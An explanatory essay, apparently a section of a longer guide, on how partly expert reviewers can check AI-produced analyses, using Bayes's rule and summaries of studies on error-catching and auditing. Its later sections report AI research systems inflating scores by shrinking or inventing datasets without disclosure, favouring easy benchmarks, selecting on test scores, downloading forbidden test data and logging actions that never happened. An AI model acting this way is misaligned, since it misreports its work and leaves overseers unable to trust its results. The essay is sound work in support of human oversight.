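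In the example above, the two views lead to the same answer but different degrees of confidence. A preemptionist who goes by the record is 90% confident whether or not the manager's judgement agrees with the system's. Combining the record with that judgement gives about 95% confidence when the manager and the system agree and 79% when they disagree. The lower figure might be enough to make the manager pay for a second look before ordering stock. If the manager tends to make the same mistakes as the system, the gap shrinks, and if the manager is a non-discriminating reflector, combining the evidence gives 90%, the same as the record alone.

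Lange's detailed rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests. Users should defer to the system by default, but withhold or revisit that deference if the question lies outside its tested domain, if there are signs of bias or recurring error, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. The hotel orders clearly meet the last condition. Some preemptionists could reach the same result by saying that the deletion discredits the system as an authority on this firm's orders. Lange adds that few current systems have the sustained accuracy and continuing checks needed to be authorities, although some medical imaging systems come close.

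### When a judgement makes its evidence redundant

Ignoring the evidence behind a judgement would cost nothing if the judgement already reflected all that the evidence could tell the reviewer. Philosophers describe this as screening off. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, gives the example of a detective who finds a suspect's fingerprints at the scene of a crime. They are evidence of guilt because they suggest that the suspect was there. Once the detective knows that the suspect was there at the time, the fingerprints add nothing. If J is the producer's judgement that a claim H is true, and E is the evidence behind it, J screens off E when

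P(H | E, J) = P(H | J).

A reviewer who knows the judgement then becomes neither more nor less confident on seeing the evidence.

Weatherson argues that people's own judgements do not screen off the evidence they used. If a judgement replaced its evidence, a further judgement based on that one would replace it in turn, and so on until no evidence was left. In one of his examples, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a $70 bill and add a 20% tip. One calculates that each share is $42, and the other gets $45. Some philosophers think both friends should now be about equally confident in the two answers. Weatherson finds this odd, because half the bill is $35, the tip on it is $7, and the friend who said $42 still has that calculation to go on.

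The reviewer's case is different because the judgement is somebody else's. When the manager can work out the answer, as with the total of a column of orders, the evidence screens off the AI system's judgement, so a manager who has added up the column carefully learns almost nothing from hearing that the system got the same total. When the manager can't understand the evidence, as with the code for the margin of error, the reverse holds, and a manager who knows the system's judgement learns nothing more from reading the code. This is roughly the difference between translucent and opaque dependence, applied to single steps.

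Most of the manager's steps lie in between, and the condition often fails for them. One cause is that a judgement is usually vaguer than the evidence for it. Suppose the AI system calls a forecast "good" whenever its test error is below 15%, and 80% of the forecasts it has called good proved accurate enough to order stock on. Among those with errors below 8%, 90% were accurate enough, but among those with errors from 8% to 15%, only 65% were. A manager who hears only "good" should be 80% confident in the forecast, but should lower that to 65% on seeing that the test error is 11%.

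The condition also fails if the reviewer can recognise that the producer misread the evidence, or knows something that changes what the evidence means, as the manager does about the 212 dropped orders.

### Evidence that evidence exists

A reviewer often learns that the producer has evidence but can't assess it. The philosopher Richard Feldman claimed in 2007 that "evidence of evidence is evidence", meaning that a sign that evidence for a claim exists also supports the claim. If a newspaper reports that researchers have strong evidence linking a chemical to cancer, readers should take the link more seriously, even though they haven't seen the data.

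Fitelson (2011), in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*, answered with an example about a pack of cards. Somebody draws a card at random, and John knows which one it is. You learn only that it is black. That doubles the chance that it is the ace of spades, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, and so doubles the chance that John knows it is the ace of spades, which would prove that it is an ace. But the chance that it is an ace stays the same, because 4 in 52 equals 2 in 26.

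Another of his cases shows that adding the further evidence may not help. Learning that Joe has a full head of white hair makes it more likely that he is over 35, and being over 35 is some evidence of baldness. But the two facts together rule out baldness.

Roche's *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off* gives a condition under which a sign that someone has evidence for a claim is itself evidence for the claim. The sign must not make the claim less likely, either on the assumption that the person has the evidence or on the assumption that they don't. Suppose the claim is that a card is an ace, and the evidence is that it is the ace of spades. Learning that the card is black fails the condition, because if the card is not the ace of spades, learning this lowers the chance of an ace from 3 in 51 to 1 in 25. A careful colleague's confidence can meet the condition. If an email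 puts a meeting at 4.30 tomorrow but the colleague is sure it is at 3.30 today, you have reason to be less sure of the email, because the colleague has probably heard something you haven't.

Tal and Comesaña, in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, argue that Fitelson's card example does not refute the version of the slogan that matters. Learning that the card is black makes one specific proof more likely, but it does not make it more likely that some proof exists, because it rules out the two red aces while making the two black ones more likely. Their version also has exceptions, such as "There is evidence that it rained here a million years ago, but it didn't", which entails both that the evidence exists and that the conclusion is false. They therefore require that the sign not defeat the evidence it points to, but McCutcheon, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*,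 offers a counterexample to this requirement too.

The manager can run into Fitelson's problem too. Suppose the log shows that the program tested its model on last year's spring months, but the manager has not seen the score. The entry makes it more likely that a good spring score exists, since a score requires a test, but it also makes it more likely that a bad one exists. If the program would have run the test whether the model was good or bad, the entry is no evidence that the forecast is good. The same is true of a folder of validation files that the manager can't read, and selective reporting makes the problem worse. The careful colleague's confidence is itself a sign of good evidence, but an AI system's confidence is such a sign only if it is usually lower when the evidence is weak.

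### What a clean review is worth

A reviewer can combine the track record and the check using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The track record gives the chance of error before the check. How far the check should change that chance depends on the reviewer's catch rate (the share of errors they flag) and false-alarm rate (the share of sound items they flag).

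If a claim has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer has the 44% catch rate and 10% false-alarm rate that Dong and colleagues measured among experts checking AI ratings, then 200 of every 1,000 claims are wrong. The reviewer flags 88 of these and passes 112. Of the 800 sound claims, the reviewer flags 80 and passes 720. So about 13% of the claims that pass are wrong (112 of 832), as are about 52% of the flagged claims (88 of 168).

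| Chance of error before the check | After a clean review | After a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 19% |
| 20% | 13% | 52% |
| 40% | 29% | 75% |

A clean review gives little reassurance here. If the manager's only record comes from an older version of the system, the true starting figure could easily be 40% rather than 20%, and that uncertainty matters more than the review does. A flag is much more informative, but at these rates it only justifies looking further.

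The starting figure must come from work that has not already passed the same check. If 20% is the error rate among claims that earlier reviewers had passed, it already reflects their review, so applying the formula would count the benefit of review twice.

When the catch rate equals the false-alarm rate, the check gives the reviewer no information about whether a claim is right. A reviewer who flags 10% of wrong claims and 10% of sound ones passes 90% of each, so the share of wrong claims is the same among those that pass as among those that came in. Such a reviewer is Goldman's non-discriminating reflector. The two rates can easily be equal in one part of a reviewer's work while the overall figures look respectable.

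Suppose 500 of the 1,000 claims are about the garden trade and 500 are about statistics, with 100 errors in each group. The manager catches 78% of the trade errors but only 10% of the statistical ones, and wrongly flags 10% of the correct claims in both groups. The overall catch rate is still 44%. A trade claim that passes review has about a 6% chance of being wrong, but a statistical claim that passes still has the 20% chance it started with. Applying the 13% average to both would make the manager trust the trade claims too little and the statistical claims too much.

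Shared blind spots have this effect whenever the producer and reviewer learned the same mistaken rule or are the same model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents that an AI model had written. Two reviews by that model caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together caught 56.7%. Song cautions that the other models may simply have been better reviewers.

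Several reviewers can all miss the same errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors, and together the systems caught 93. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper, so a clean report from every system would have been poor evidence that nothing was missing.

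### Checking a sample

A manager with an afternoon can check only some of the claims in the folder. If 5% of the claims are wrong, and the manager checks 20 at random and catches every error among them, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the manager catches only 44% of errors, each claim has a 2.2% chance of being both wrong and caught, and the chance of finding at least one error falls to 1 − 0.978²⁰, or about 36%. To have a 95% chance, a manager who catches every error needs to check 59 claims, and one who catches 44% needs to check 135.

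Finding no errors is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Even if 32% of the claims were wrong, checking a sample of 20 at that catch rate would find no real errors about 5% of the time. If the false-alarm rate is 10%, the manager should also expect about two false flags in the sample and fewer than one real one, so somebody has to follow up each flag before it counts as an error.

A full check is worthwhile when it takes less time or money than the errors it would prevent are expected to. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on short drafts that it could check completely with nine lookups. It caught 32% of the defective drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Nine lookups took 27 minutes, or 4.5% of 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile whenever more than 4.5%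 of drafts were defective. The manager can do the same calculation. If a statistician charges £1,500 for a complete check and a bad stock order would cost £30,000, the statistician is worth hiring when the chance of a serious error is above 5%, assuming the check would find it. The statistician is therefore still worth hiring after a clean review that leaves the chance at 13%.

The sampling figures hold only if the reviewer draws the sample. An AI system asked for 20 claims to check could pick ones it has already verified. Even without intending to mislead, it might pick the claims with the tidiest records, which are the easiest to offer and probably the most likely to be right. A clean result then becomes almost as likely when the rest of the work is bad as when it is good, so it loses its value as evidence. Asking the system to choose at random doesn't help, because the reviewer would have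 to take its word that it had.

Once the system can no longer change the report, the manager should instead number the claims in it and pick some at random with dice or a spreadsheet. Numbering them from the report matters as much as picking at random, because a claim the system left off its own list could never be drawn. If the record behind a chosen claim is missing, the claim should count as a failure, because replacing it with one that has a complete record would let the producer influence which claims are checked.

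Random checks are useful for estimating how many claims are wrong, but they can easily miss a single disastrous one. If one of a report's 200 claims is disastrous, a random sample of 20 has a 10% chance of including it. The manager should therefore also check the claims that the stock order depends on most, and anything that looks odd to someone who knows the trade. These results should be kept separate from the random sample, because including errors found by looking in suspicious places would make the whole report seem worse than it is.

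## What errors do partly expert people catch in AI work?

The value of a check depends on what share of the errors the reviewer catches, which the manager can't easily know. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested people in nearly the same position. Their ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and regularly used marketing data, but had never worked as programmers or data scientists. They read an AI model's answers to eight questions about an imaginary TV company, based on 27 weeks of marketing and sales data. They saw a plain-English account of the methods and results, but not the code. The researchers had corrected this account wherever it misdescribed the code.

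Virk and Liu took several steps to make participants suspicious. Every task included a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, participants had to restate the method in their own words before criticising it, and the top three earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. Even so, participants didn't catch any flaw consistently. Many flaws were caught by only one person, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad business decision.

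Several of the missed flaws lay within the participants' own field. Most participants did not notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored the time of year. The AI searched for the marketing spending that would maximise sales only within the range the company had already tried, and nobody pointed out that the company could spend more. One participant objected to a sound step, and wanted the AI to use more data for testing the model than for building it.

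Of the 79 flaws the participants pointed out, 72% involved technical content and 33% involved marketing, with some counting as both. The analyses may have had more technical flaws to find, so these figures don't show that the participants were better at statistics than at marketing. Still, a manager who expects to catch 78% of the errors about, say, the garden trade is probably too optimistic. Virk and Liu think people miss such errors because it is hard to apply familiar knowledge in an unfamiliar technical setting. For example, someone who plans every December around Christmas may not think of Christmas while reading about correlations.

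A second survey, with 18 new participants, tried two other layouts. One split the account into labelled steps. The other also listed two alternative methods for each step, in case people accepted the AI's choices because they could not think of others. More people noticed one simple flaw when they saw the steps without the alternatives. The AI had to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000. Eight of nine people with this layout noticed the flaw, compared with four of nine who also saw the alternatives and five of ten in the first survey.

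Two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical, and the extra text may have distracted people from a simple mistake. But on four other tasks, the people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws, and those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. With nine people per version, some of these differences are probably due to chance. The analyses came from Llama 3.1, a 2024 model. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but that would not make the remaining ones easier to notice.

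### Does more expertise raise the catch rate?

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared how often programmers with different levels of expertise fixed faults in programs written with AI. Thirty-six people each used an AI agent to write six short Python programs. Two of each person's programs had a fault that the automatic tests did not reveal, and participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of these faults, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. The beginner and advanced figures each rest on only about a dozen attempts, because there were six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

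Whether a fault was fixed depended at least as much on the fault as on the programmer. Participants fixed the fault 75% of the time in one task and 8% in another, so the share of errors reviewers catch can vary widely even within a field they know.

In the task with the 75% rate, the program kept a running total of a member's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not. In 65 of the 71 attempts at silent faults, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but only 35 attempts produced evidence of the fault. Five times the participant didn't understand the evidence on screen, and four times the participant recognised the fault but failed to fix it. Most failures therefore came from checking the wrong thing, or nothing beyond the compulsory tests. Choosing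 the right check does not always take programming skill, since anyone who has returned a purchase could suggest the refund test.

Expertise made less difference when the fault lay in how the analysis had defined the problem. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 staff at a large technology company had half an hour to build a model predicting which employees would leave, using an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions made clear, and the agent usually got around this by inventing the missing column. It might, for instance, label people who worked long hours as leavers and then use their hours to predict that label. This error, which data scientists call label leakage, can produce a model with a reported accuracy of 90% or more that only reproduces the agent's own rule.

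Of the fifteen participants who produced a model, eleven had label leakage in theirs, and none of the eleven noticed. These were four of the six participants with more data-science expertise and seven of the nine with less, too small a difference to mean much in a group this size. Only two participants, both data scientists, showed that they had recognised the problem or deliberately avoided it. The conditions were hard on the experts, several of whom spent the half hour exploring the data and never finished. But the participants had directed the work themselves, which should have given them a better chance of noticing the leakage than a reviewer who sees the work only at the end.

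The high accuracy was one sign of trouble. Explaining it takes some statistics, but someone who works in personnel might well doubt that anyone can predict resignations so accurately.

Catching other errors depends on knowing a particular fact. In the experiment on teaching videos by Dong and colleagues, one narrator said that DNA copying happens in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but cells copy their DNA before meiosis begins. The AI tool caught the mistake, but all 12 human raters accepted the explanation. They had teaching experience, though not necessarily in biology, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge. The raters' 44% catch rate is for different errors, which the researchers planted in the tool's ratings after excluding any that needed knowledge from outside the video. Reviewers without the relevant knowledge would probably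 catch a smaller share of mistakes like the one about DNA.

### Mistakes on the page and things left out

Ma and colleagues also had their participants review a flawed analysis without AI help. More than half of the participants caught most of the errors that the text stated openly. For example, 70% objected that the analysis, which was about the use of a software tool, left out people who had not adopted the tool. But almost nobody caught claims that didn't match the evidence given for them. No participant noticed that one passage reported correlations of about −0.005, which is practically no relationship, and then explained what a negative relationship would imply. A reviewer who knew how small −0.005 is could find this error by comparing the explanation with the number nearby.

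Omissions are also hard to catch, because the reviewer has to think of something the page doesn't mention. In Virk and Liu's first survey, people flagged wrong steps more often than missing ones. When the AI chose extra variables to help predict sales, nobody named a missing one, although the delayed effect of marketing was an obvious candidate.

Even full experts may not look in the right place for errors. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked ten scientists at a NASA research centre to judge an AI system's answers to questions about their own papers. The system used Mixtral 8x7B, a small and now very dated model that made many mistakes. Without prompting, all ten caught misreadings of their papers, but only one noticed invented details in a citation, and that was because the system had got the scientist's own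 name wrong.

The researchers then gave the scientists a checklist of possible errors, and at least five more found false citation details. Some of this improvement may have come from looking at the answers a second time. Still, checking a citation requires only the title page of the paper, so a partly expert reviewer with the same checklist could probably do it as well as the author. The scientists' expertise was most useful for catching the misreadings, which hardly anyone else would have recognised.

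A different display can also make omissions easier to see. In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 regular users of AI agents reviewed finished office jobs, such as screening job applicants or sorting news articles. In some sessions they saw the chat with the agent and its output. In others they could also open a diagram showing the inputs and outputs of each step. Every job contained an error. Participants judged that the job had gone wrong in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it.

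| Error in the finished job | Correct verdicts, chat only | Correct verdicts, with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| A fictional place counted as a location in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Two groups of articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Non-fiction books never reached a third spreadsheet page | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Old customer reviews went in along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

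The diagram helped most when the error changed the diagram's shape. The missing spreadsheet page appeared as a missing line, and one participant remarked, "There should be a third branch." The diagram added little with the fictional place, because the screening step was correctly positioned and only its verdict was wrong. Its usefulness with the old reviews fell between these two cases. The agent had read them but never used them to remove duplicates, so the diagram lacked a connection between two steps, which most people overlooked.

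Participants who looked only at the output gave a correct verdict in 1 of 10 sessions. Those who compared sources, for instance by checking the output against the original request, were correct in 17 of 23. The comparison was especially important for the articles and the books, where the mistake was in the instructions and the agent had more or less followed them. People who compare sources may also be more careful in other ways, so the comparison may not explain the whole gap. Every job contained an error, so the experiment measured how often people caught errors but not how often they raised false alarms, and someone who distrusted everything would have got full marks.

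### Processes that look reasonable

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an AI agent that operates a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, participants asked the agent to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, and one of them added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

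The participants also asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six people noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which changed the price. Two people noticed, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

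In the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of the agent's record and asked participants whether the agent's answers were correct. A flowchart showed the steps in order, a written summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist set out what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the written summary and 65% with the checklist. These figures are rough because each summary came with different tasks and eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process looked reasonable or that they would have done something similar.

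This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that a diagram of the steps helped. The results probably differ because the two experiments involved different errors. Reviewers can see from a diagram that a step is missing or leads to the wrong place, but a step that failed looks much the same as one that worked. A plan that resembles a statistician's is no evidence that the 212 orders were mistakes.

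Judging the outcome instead of the process works better only if the reviewer has something to judge it against. Wu and colleagues' participants usually failed when they looked at the output alone, often because they checked that the expected entries were there but not that they were right. One of them compared this to trusting the summary on a bank statement. The checklist probably worked better than the flowchart because it listed the conditions the answer had to meet. A manager could write a similar list before opening the report, including the hotel chain's usual order, the date of the spring promotion and the products the firm has stopped selling.

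The third study, with new participants and an agent running on GPT-5, compared the ordinary record with a display that linked the checklist to the relevant steps and screenshots. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Participants took about 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the ordinary record, though with so few people the true difference could be zero. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers in each condition. The gain came entirely from correct answers, because participants wrongly rejected two of them with the ordinary record and none with the new display.

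The new display also made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Their average confidence in these answers was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the old display. The new display marked a requirement with a green tick whenever the agent's own record listed it as met, even if the record was wrong. Several participants checked the parts with clear answers, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. One of them pointed out that it was possible to check individual facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete.

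### Confidence and correction

Dissanayake and colleagues found that confidence was a poor guide there too. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a silent fault, they rated their confidence that the program met its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was more informative, with participants averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, although finding and repairing a fault takes longer than missing it.

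People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also informative, but only when compared with their own other ratings. Sixteen participants caught one silent fault and missed another. Ten of them said they had checked more thoroughly on the one they caught, and only one said the opposite. So a manager learns more by asking themselves whether they checked a page as carefully as the last one than by asking whether they are sure about it.

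An obvious failure can make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed a silent fault in 12 of 24 attempts when it came straight after a program that visibly failed its tests, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, and the tasks were not all the same, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, the manager who has just found the missing hotel orders will be most alert when checking the next item, and could relax after a single item that turns out to be fine.

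In a study by Dong and colleagues, raters scored each video themselves before seeing an AI tool's scores. The researchers had shifted some of the AI scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The raters caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. They caught undeserved praise (51%) somewhat more often than undeserved criticism (40%). Yet they seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a sound AI score.

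Dong and colleagues present this as a gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. But raters are often right to keep their own score when someone else's is bad, and these raters could do so because they had already formed a judgement. Many reviewers have no judgement of their own to rely on. The three people who noticed that the aquarium's youth price was a guess still did not work out the correct saving.

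## How much do logs and code reveal that the final report hides?

Some errors can't be detected from the final report alone. A reported test error of 6%, for example, looks the same whether the program tried one model or three hundred before getting that figure. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for such problems in two AI scientist systems from 2025, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which carry out machine learning research projects from the first idea to the finished paper.

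### Four ways to flatter a result

Any published task might have been in the training data of the language models inside these systems, so the researchers invented one. Each item is a row of symbols in four shapes and four colours, and a hidden rule accepts or rejects the row. A rule might require exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place and an even number of squares. The AI scientist system gets labelled examples and must develop a method that predicts the labels of new rows. Because the researchers had made the data, they knew what an honest result could look like.

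The first test examined how AI systems choose benchmarks, the datasets on which researchers measure a method. An easy benchmark makes any method look good. The researchers listed 20 datasets of increasing difficulty under random five-letter names, each with a supposed best score to date, and asked each system to choose four. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it chose any, regardless of how the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 tended to choose datasets with high scores. The easiest of five groups accounted for 47% of its choices, compared with 18% when the researchers left the scores out.

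The second test looked for data leakage, which happens when a model learns from the data meant for testing it. The researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that no honest method could score much above 80% or 70%. They found no leakage, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another. The code showed that the system had got these scores by cutting down the dataset or making up a new one, which its papers did not always mention. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, in one case to save time, according to its log, and neither paper disclosed it. Anyone who knew about the reversed labels would have rejected a score of 100% at once, but only the experimenters knew about them.

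For the third test, the researchers defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. They spoiled some labels so that one measure came out lower. Neither system consistently reported the higher one. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when it was lower. In 16 of 40 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure and used others instead, such as training error.

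The last test checked whether the systems use test scores to choose between experiments. Both systems try several versions of an experiment, and an internal scoring step picks the one to take further. Test scores should play no part in this choice, because the best test score is probably due partly to luck. The researchers took five versions from each project, ranked from best to worst on every score, and reversed only the test scores. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst version before the change, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

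The manager's forecast could have the same fault. If the program kept whichever of its three models had the smallest error in October, November and December, the 6% is probably a little too good. The report gives only the chosen model's score, but the manager can count the models in the log without knowing any statistics.

### Auditing the paper and then the records

Luo and colleagues next measured how much the logs and code help an auditor find these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether each project did. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

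| Fault | Caught, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

Suppose 20% of projects have a particular fault. By Bayes's rule, a clean audit of the paper alone would lower the chance of that fault only to 19%, while a clean audit that included the logs and code would lower it to 7%. A flag from the fuller audit would raise the chance from 20% to 39%, so most flags would still be false alarms.

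The experiment gave the auditor a description of the fault and rules for detecting it, which made the task easier, since a real reviewer seldom knows what to look for. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them by hand. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, then altered the logs to match. This sharpened the contrast between the paper and the logs and code, because nobody could have found the leakage by reading the paper if it stayed the same. The auditor got the logs and code together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. They also don't show how well a person would have done.

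Newer AI auditors are probably better. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes audits of AI agents by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each with full logs of the runs. In one check, all three models found no misconduct in any of 40 runs. Their agreement alone is weak evidence, since different models often make the same mistakes. But models from all three companies also reliably detected cheating that the researchers already knew about, though those cases were conspicuous.

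Work from newer AI systems still needs auditing. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reported on a study of 135 AI-generated papers. Of these, 114 (84%) had integrity problems, and none met all the criteria that scientists had set.

### Evidence that is present but hard to find

A log can contain evidence of an error that is still hard to find. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the organisation of the records matters. The system it describes works in rounds, each of which addresses one hypothesis through smaller jobs such as a calculation or a web search. After every job, the system saves a readable account of the job and its result, along with a checkpoint, which is a copy of the state of the work at that moment. Other software keeps every version of the code. An audit agent, an AI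 system that searches another system's records for errors or answers questions about them, can then look up any step.

The researchers had DiscoveryAgent and two other AI systems sort stars of varying brightness into seven types. They took 50 claims from each system's final report and corrupted 25 of them, for instance by raising a score, increasing a sample size or deleting a caveat. An audit agent running on GPT-5.6-Sol then had to use the records to identify the corrupted claims. The researchers repeated this with five different selections of claims to corrupt.

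They scored the auditor with a measure called F1, which combines the catch rate R with the precision P, the share of flagged claims that really were corrupted:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

A perfect auditor has an F1 of 1. An auditor that catches 24 of the 25 corrupted claims and wrongly flags one sound claim has a precision and recall of 0.96, and so an F1 of 0.96. The actual auditor averaged 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and scored lower with the other two systems' records. With only the reports, it scored between 0.135 and 0.315.

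The auditor could get those last scores without usually being wrong, because an answer of "uncertain" counted as a miss if the claim was corrupted. An auditor that correctly flagged two corrupted claims and answered "uncertain" to everything else would score 0.15, though that would be a sensible response to a report without records. Flagging all 50 claims would score 0.67 but wouldn't show which ones were corrupted.

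The auditor missed some altered figures because the true ones were hard to find in the records. One of the other systems, Kosmos, had useful data in one colour band for 44.3% of the stars, and the researchers changed this to 58.7% in the report. Only three of six audits caught the change, because the dataset summary pointed to another file for the true figure. In another case, the researchers lowered the rate at which Kosmos's program confused two rare types of star from 43% to 34%. Only five of nine audits caught this, because the true rate was in the output of a notebook, a file that mixes code with its results, rather than in the main results table.

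The third system was a general coding agent that kept everything in one large folder. Its report included a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The researchers deleted the warning, and all three audits missed the deletion. The evidence was still in the folder, but it was spread across separate experiments with nothing connecting them.

Queen and colleagues were testing their own system against its competitors, and the three sets of records differed in many ways besides their organisation. The audit also checked only whether claims matched the records, so an accurate report of a bad analysis would have passed. In a study of immune genes, for example, DiscoveryAgent identified families of related genes by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes beginning with "CD" as related, which made no biological sense and undermined that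 round's conclusion. A biologist who can't read code could recognise the mistake from a one-sentence description of the step, but would first have to find the step.

The records also exposed that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data for a protein problem, against its instructions. None of the corrupted claims had imitated this kind of violation. An audit agent traced some stored predictions back to the download and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers returned to the checkpoint from the end of the fifth round, blocked the source of the data and reran the later rounds. With only the final report, they would have had little reason to suspect the download and no earlier state to return to.

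### Eight people and 36 planted errors

Queen and colleagues also tested the audit agent with human reviewers. They had AI models plant 36 errors in a paper about one of DiscoveryAgent's runs, after removing candidates that were too obvious or practically impossible to find. Eight reviewers each had an hour to look for errors. Four had the paper and the code, and could search for keywords but not use AI. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent that could answer questions about the checkpoints.

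The four reviewers with the audit agent reported 33 problems, of which 14 matched planted errors, an average of 3.50 each. The four without it reported 21 problems, of which one matched, an average of 0.25. Some of the other reports may also have been correct, because an AI-written paper may well contain errors that nobody planted.

A difference this large is unlikely to be pure luck, even with so few people, but it has two possible causes, because one group had both better records and an AI assistant and the other had neither. The trial therefore can't show whether the checkpoints would help someone reading them without the assistant. Even the better-performing group found only about a tenth of the planted errors. The reviewers' own judgement also mattered. One reviewer disputed an inconsistency that the audit agent had flagged and pointed to a figure in the paper, and the agent then withdrew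 the objection.

### Claim drift

Errors can also enter a report without anybody altering it. AI research systems often revise a plan, rewrite the code and reinterpret the results, but the final report may still describe the original plan. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this claim drift in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*. A claim has drifted if the report still presents it as supported although it no longer matches the sources, code or experiments behind it. A change of plan is not drift if the description and conclusions change with it.

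Wang and colleagues look for drift in three places. A report may overstate earlier research by presenting a finding that held under one narrow condition as a general rule. A result may come from a different design from the one the report describes. Their own system, XCIENTIST, was supposed to improve an existing road traffic model by adding a correction, but its first version replaced the model and did worse. A conclusion may also go beyond what the experiment tested, for instance by crediting one component with improving the whole system when nobody has run the system without it.

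The researchers audited XCIENTIST and three other systems on three research problems, using a language model as the judge. Their "audit claim drift rate" is the share of claims that had drifted or could not be verified from the records. Depending on the problem and the kind of support, it ranged from 3.6% to 16.7% for XCIENTIST and from 10% to 100% for the others. The name is misleading because most of the claims it counts had missing records and no confirmed mismatch. Each check in the table below covers one claim and one kind of support, so a claim can appear more than once.

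| System | Checks | Confirmed mismatches | Could not be verified | Mismatches among these after a wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 1 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 8 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 10 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 16 |

The wider search, by a newer model with web access, helps show how much a missing record should worry a reviewer. The first audit could settle 172 of the 344 checks on the three competing systems, and found mismatches in 14 of them (8%). Among the 172 it could not settle, the wider search confirmed 113 claims and found 34 mismatches (20%). So most claims with missing records were supported, but mismatches were more than twice as common among them as among the claims the first audit could settle. The comparison is rough because the two searches had access to different evidence.

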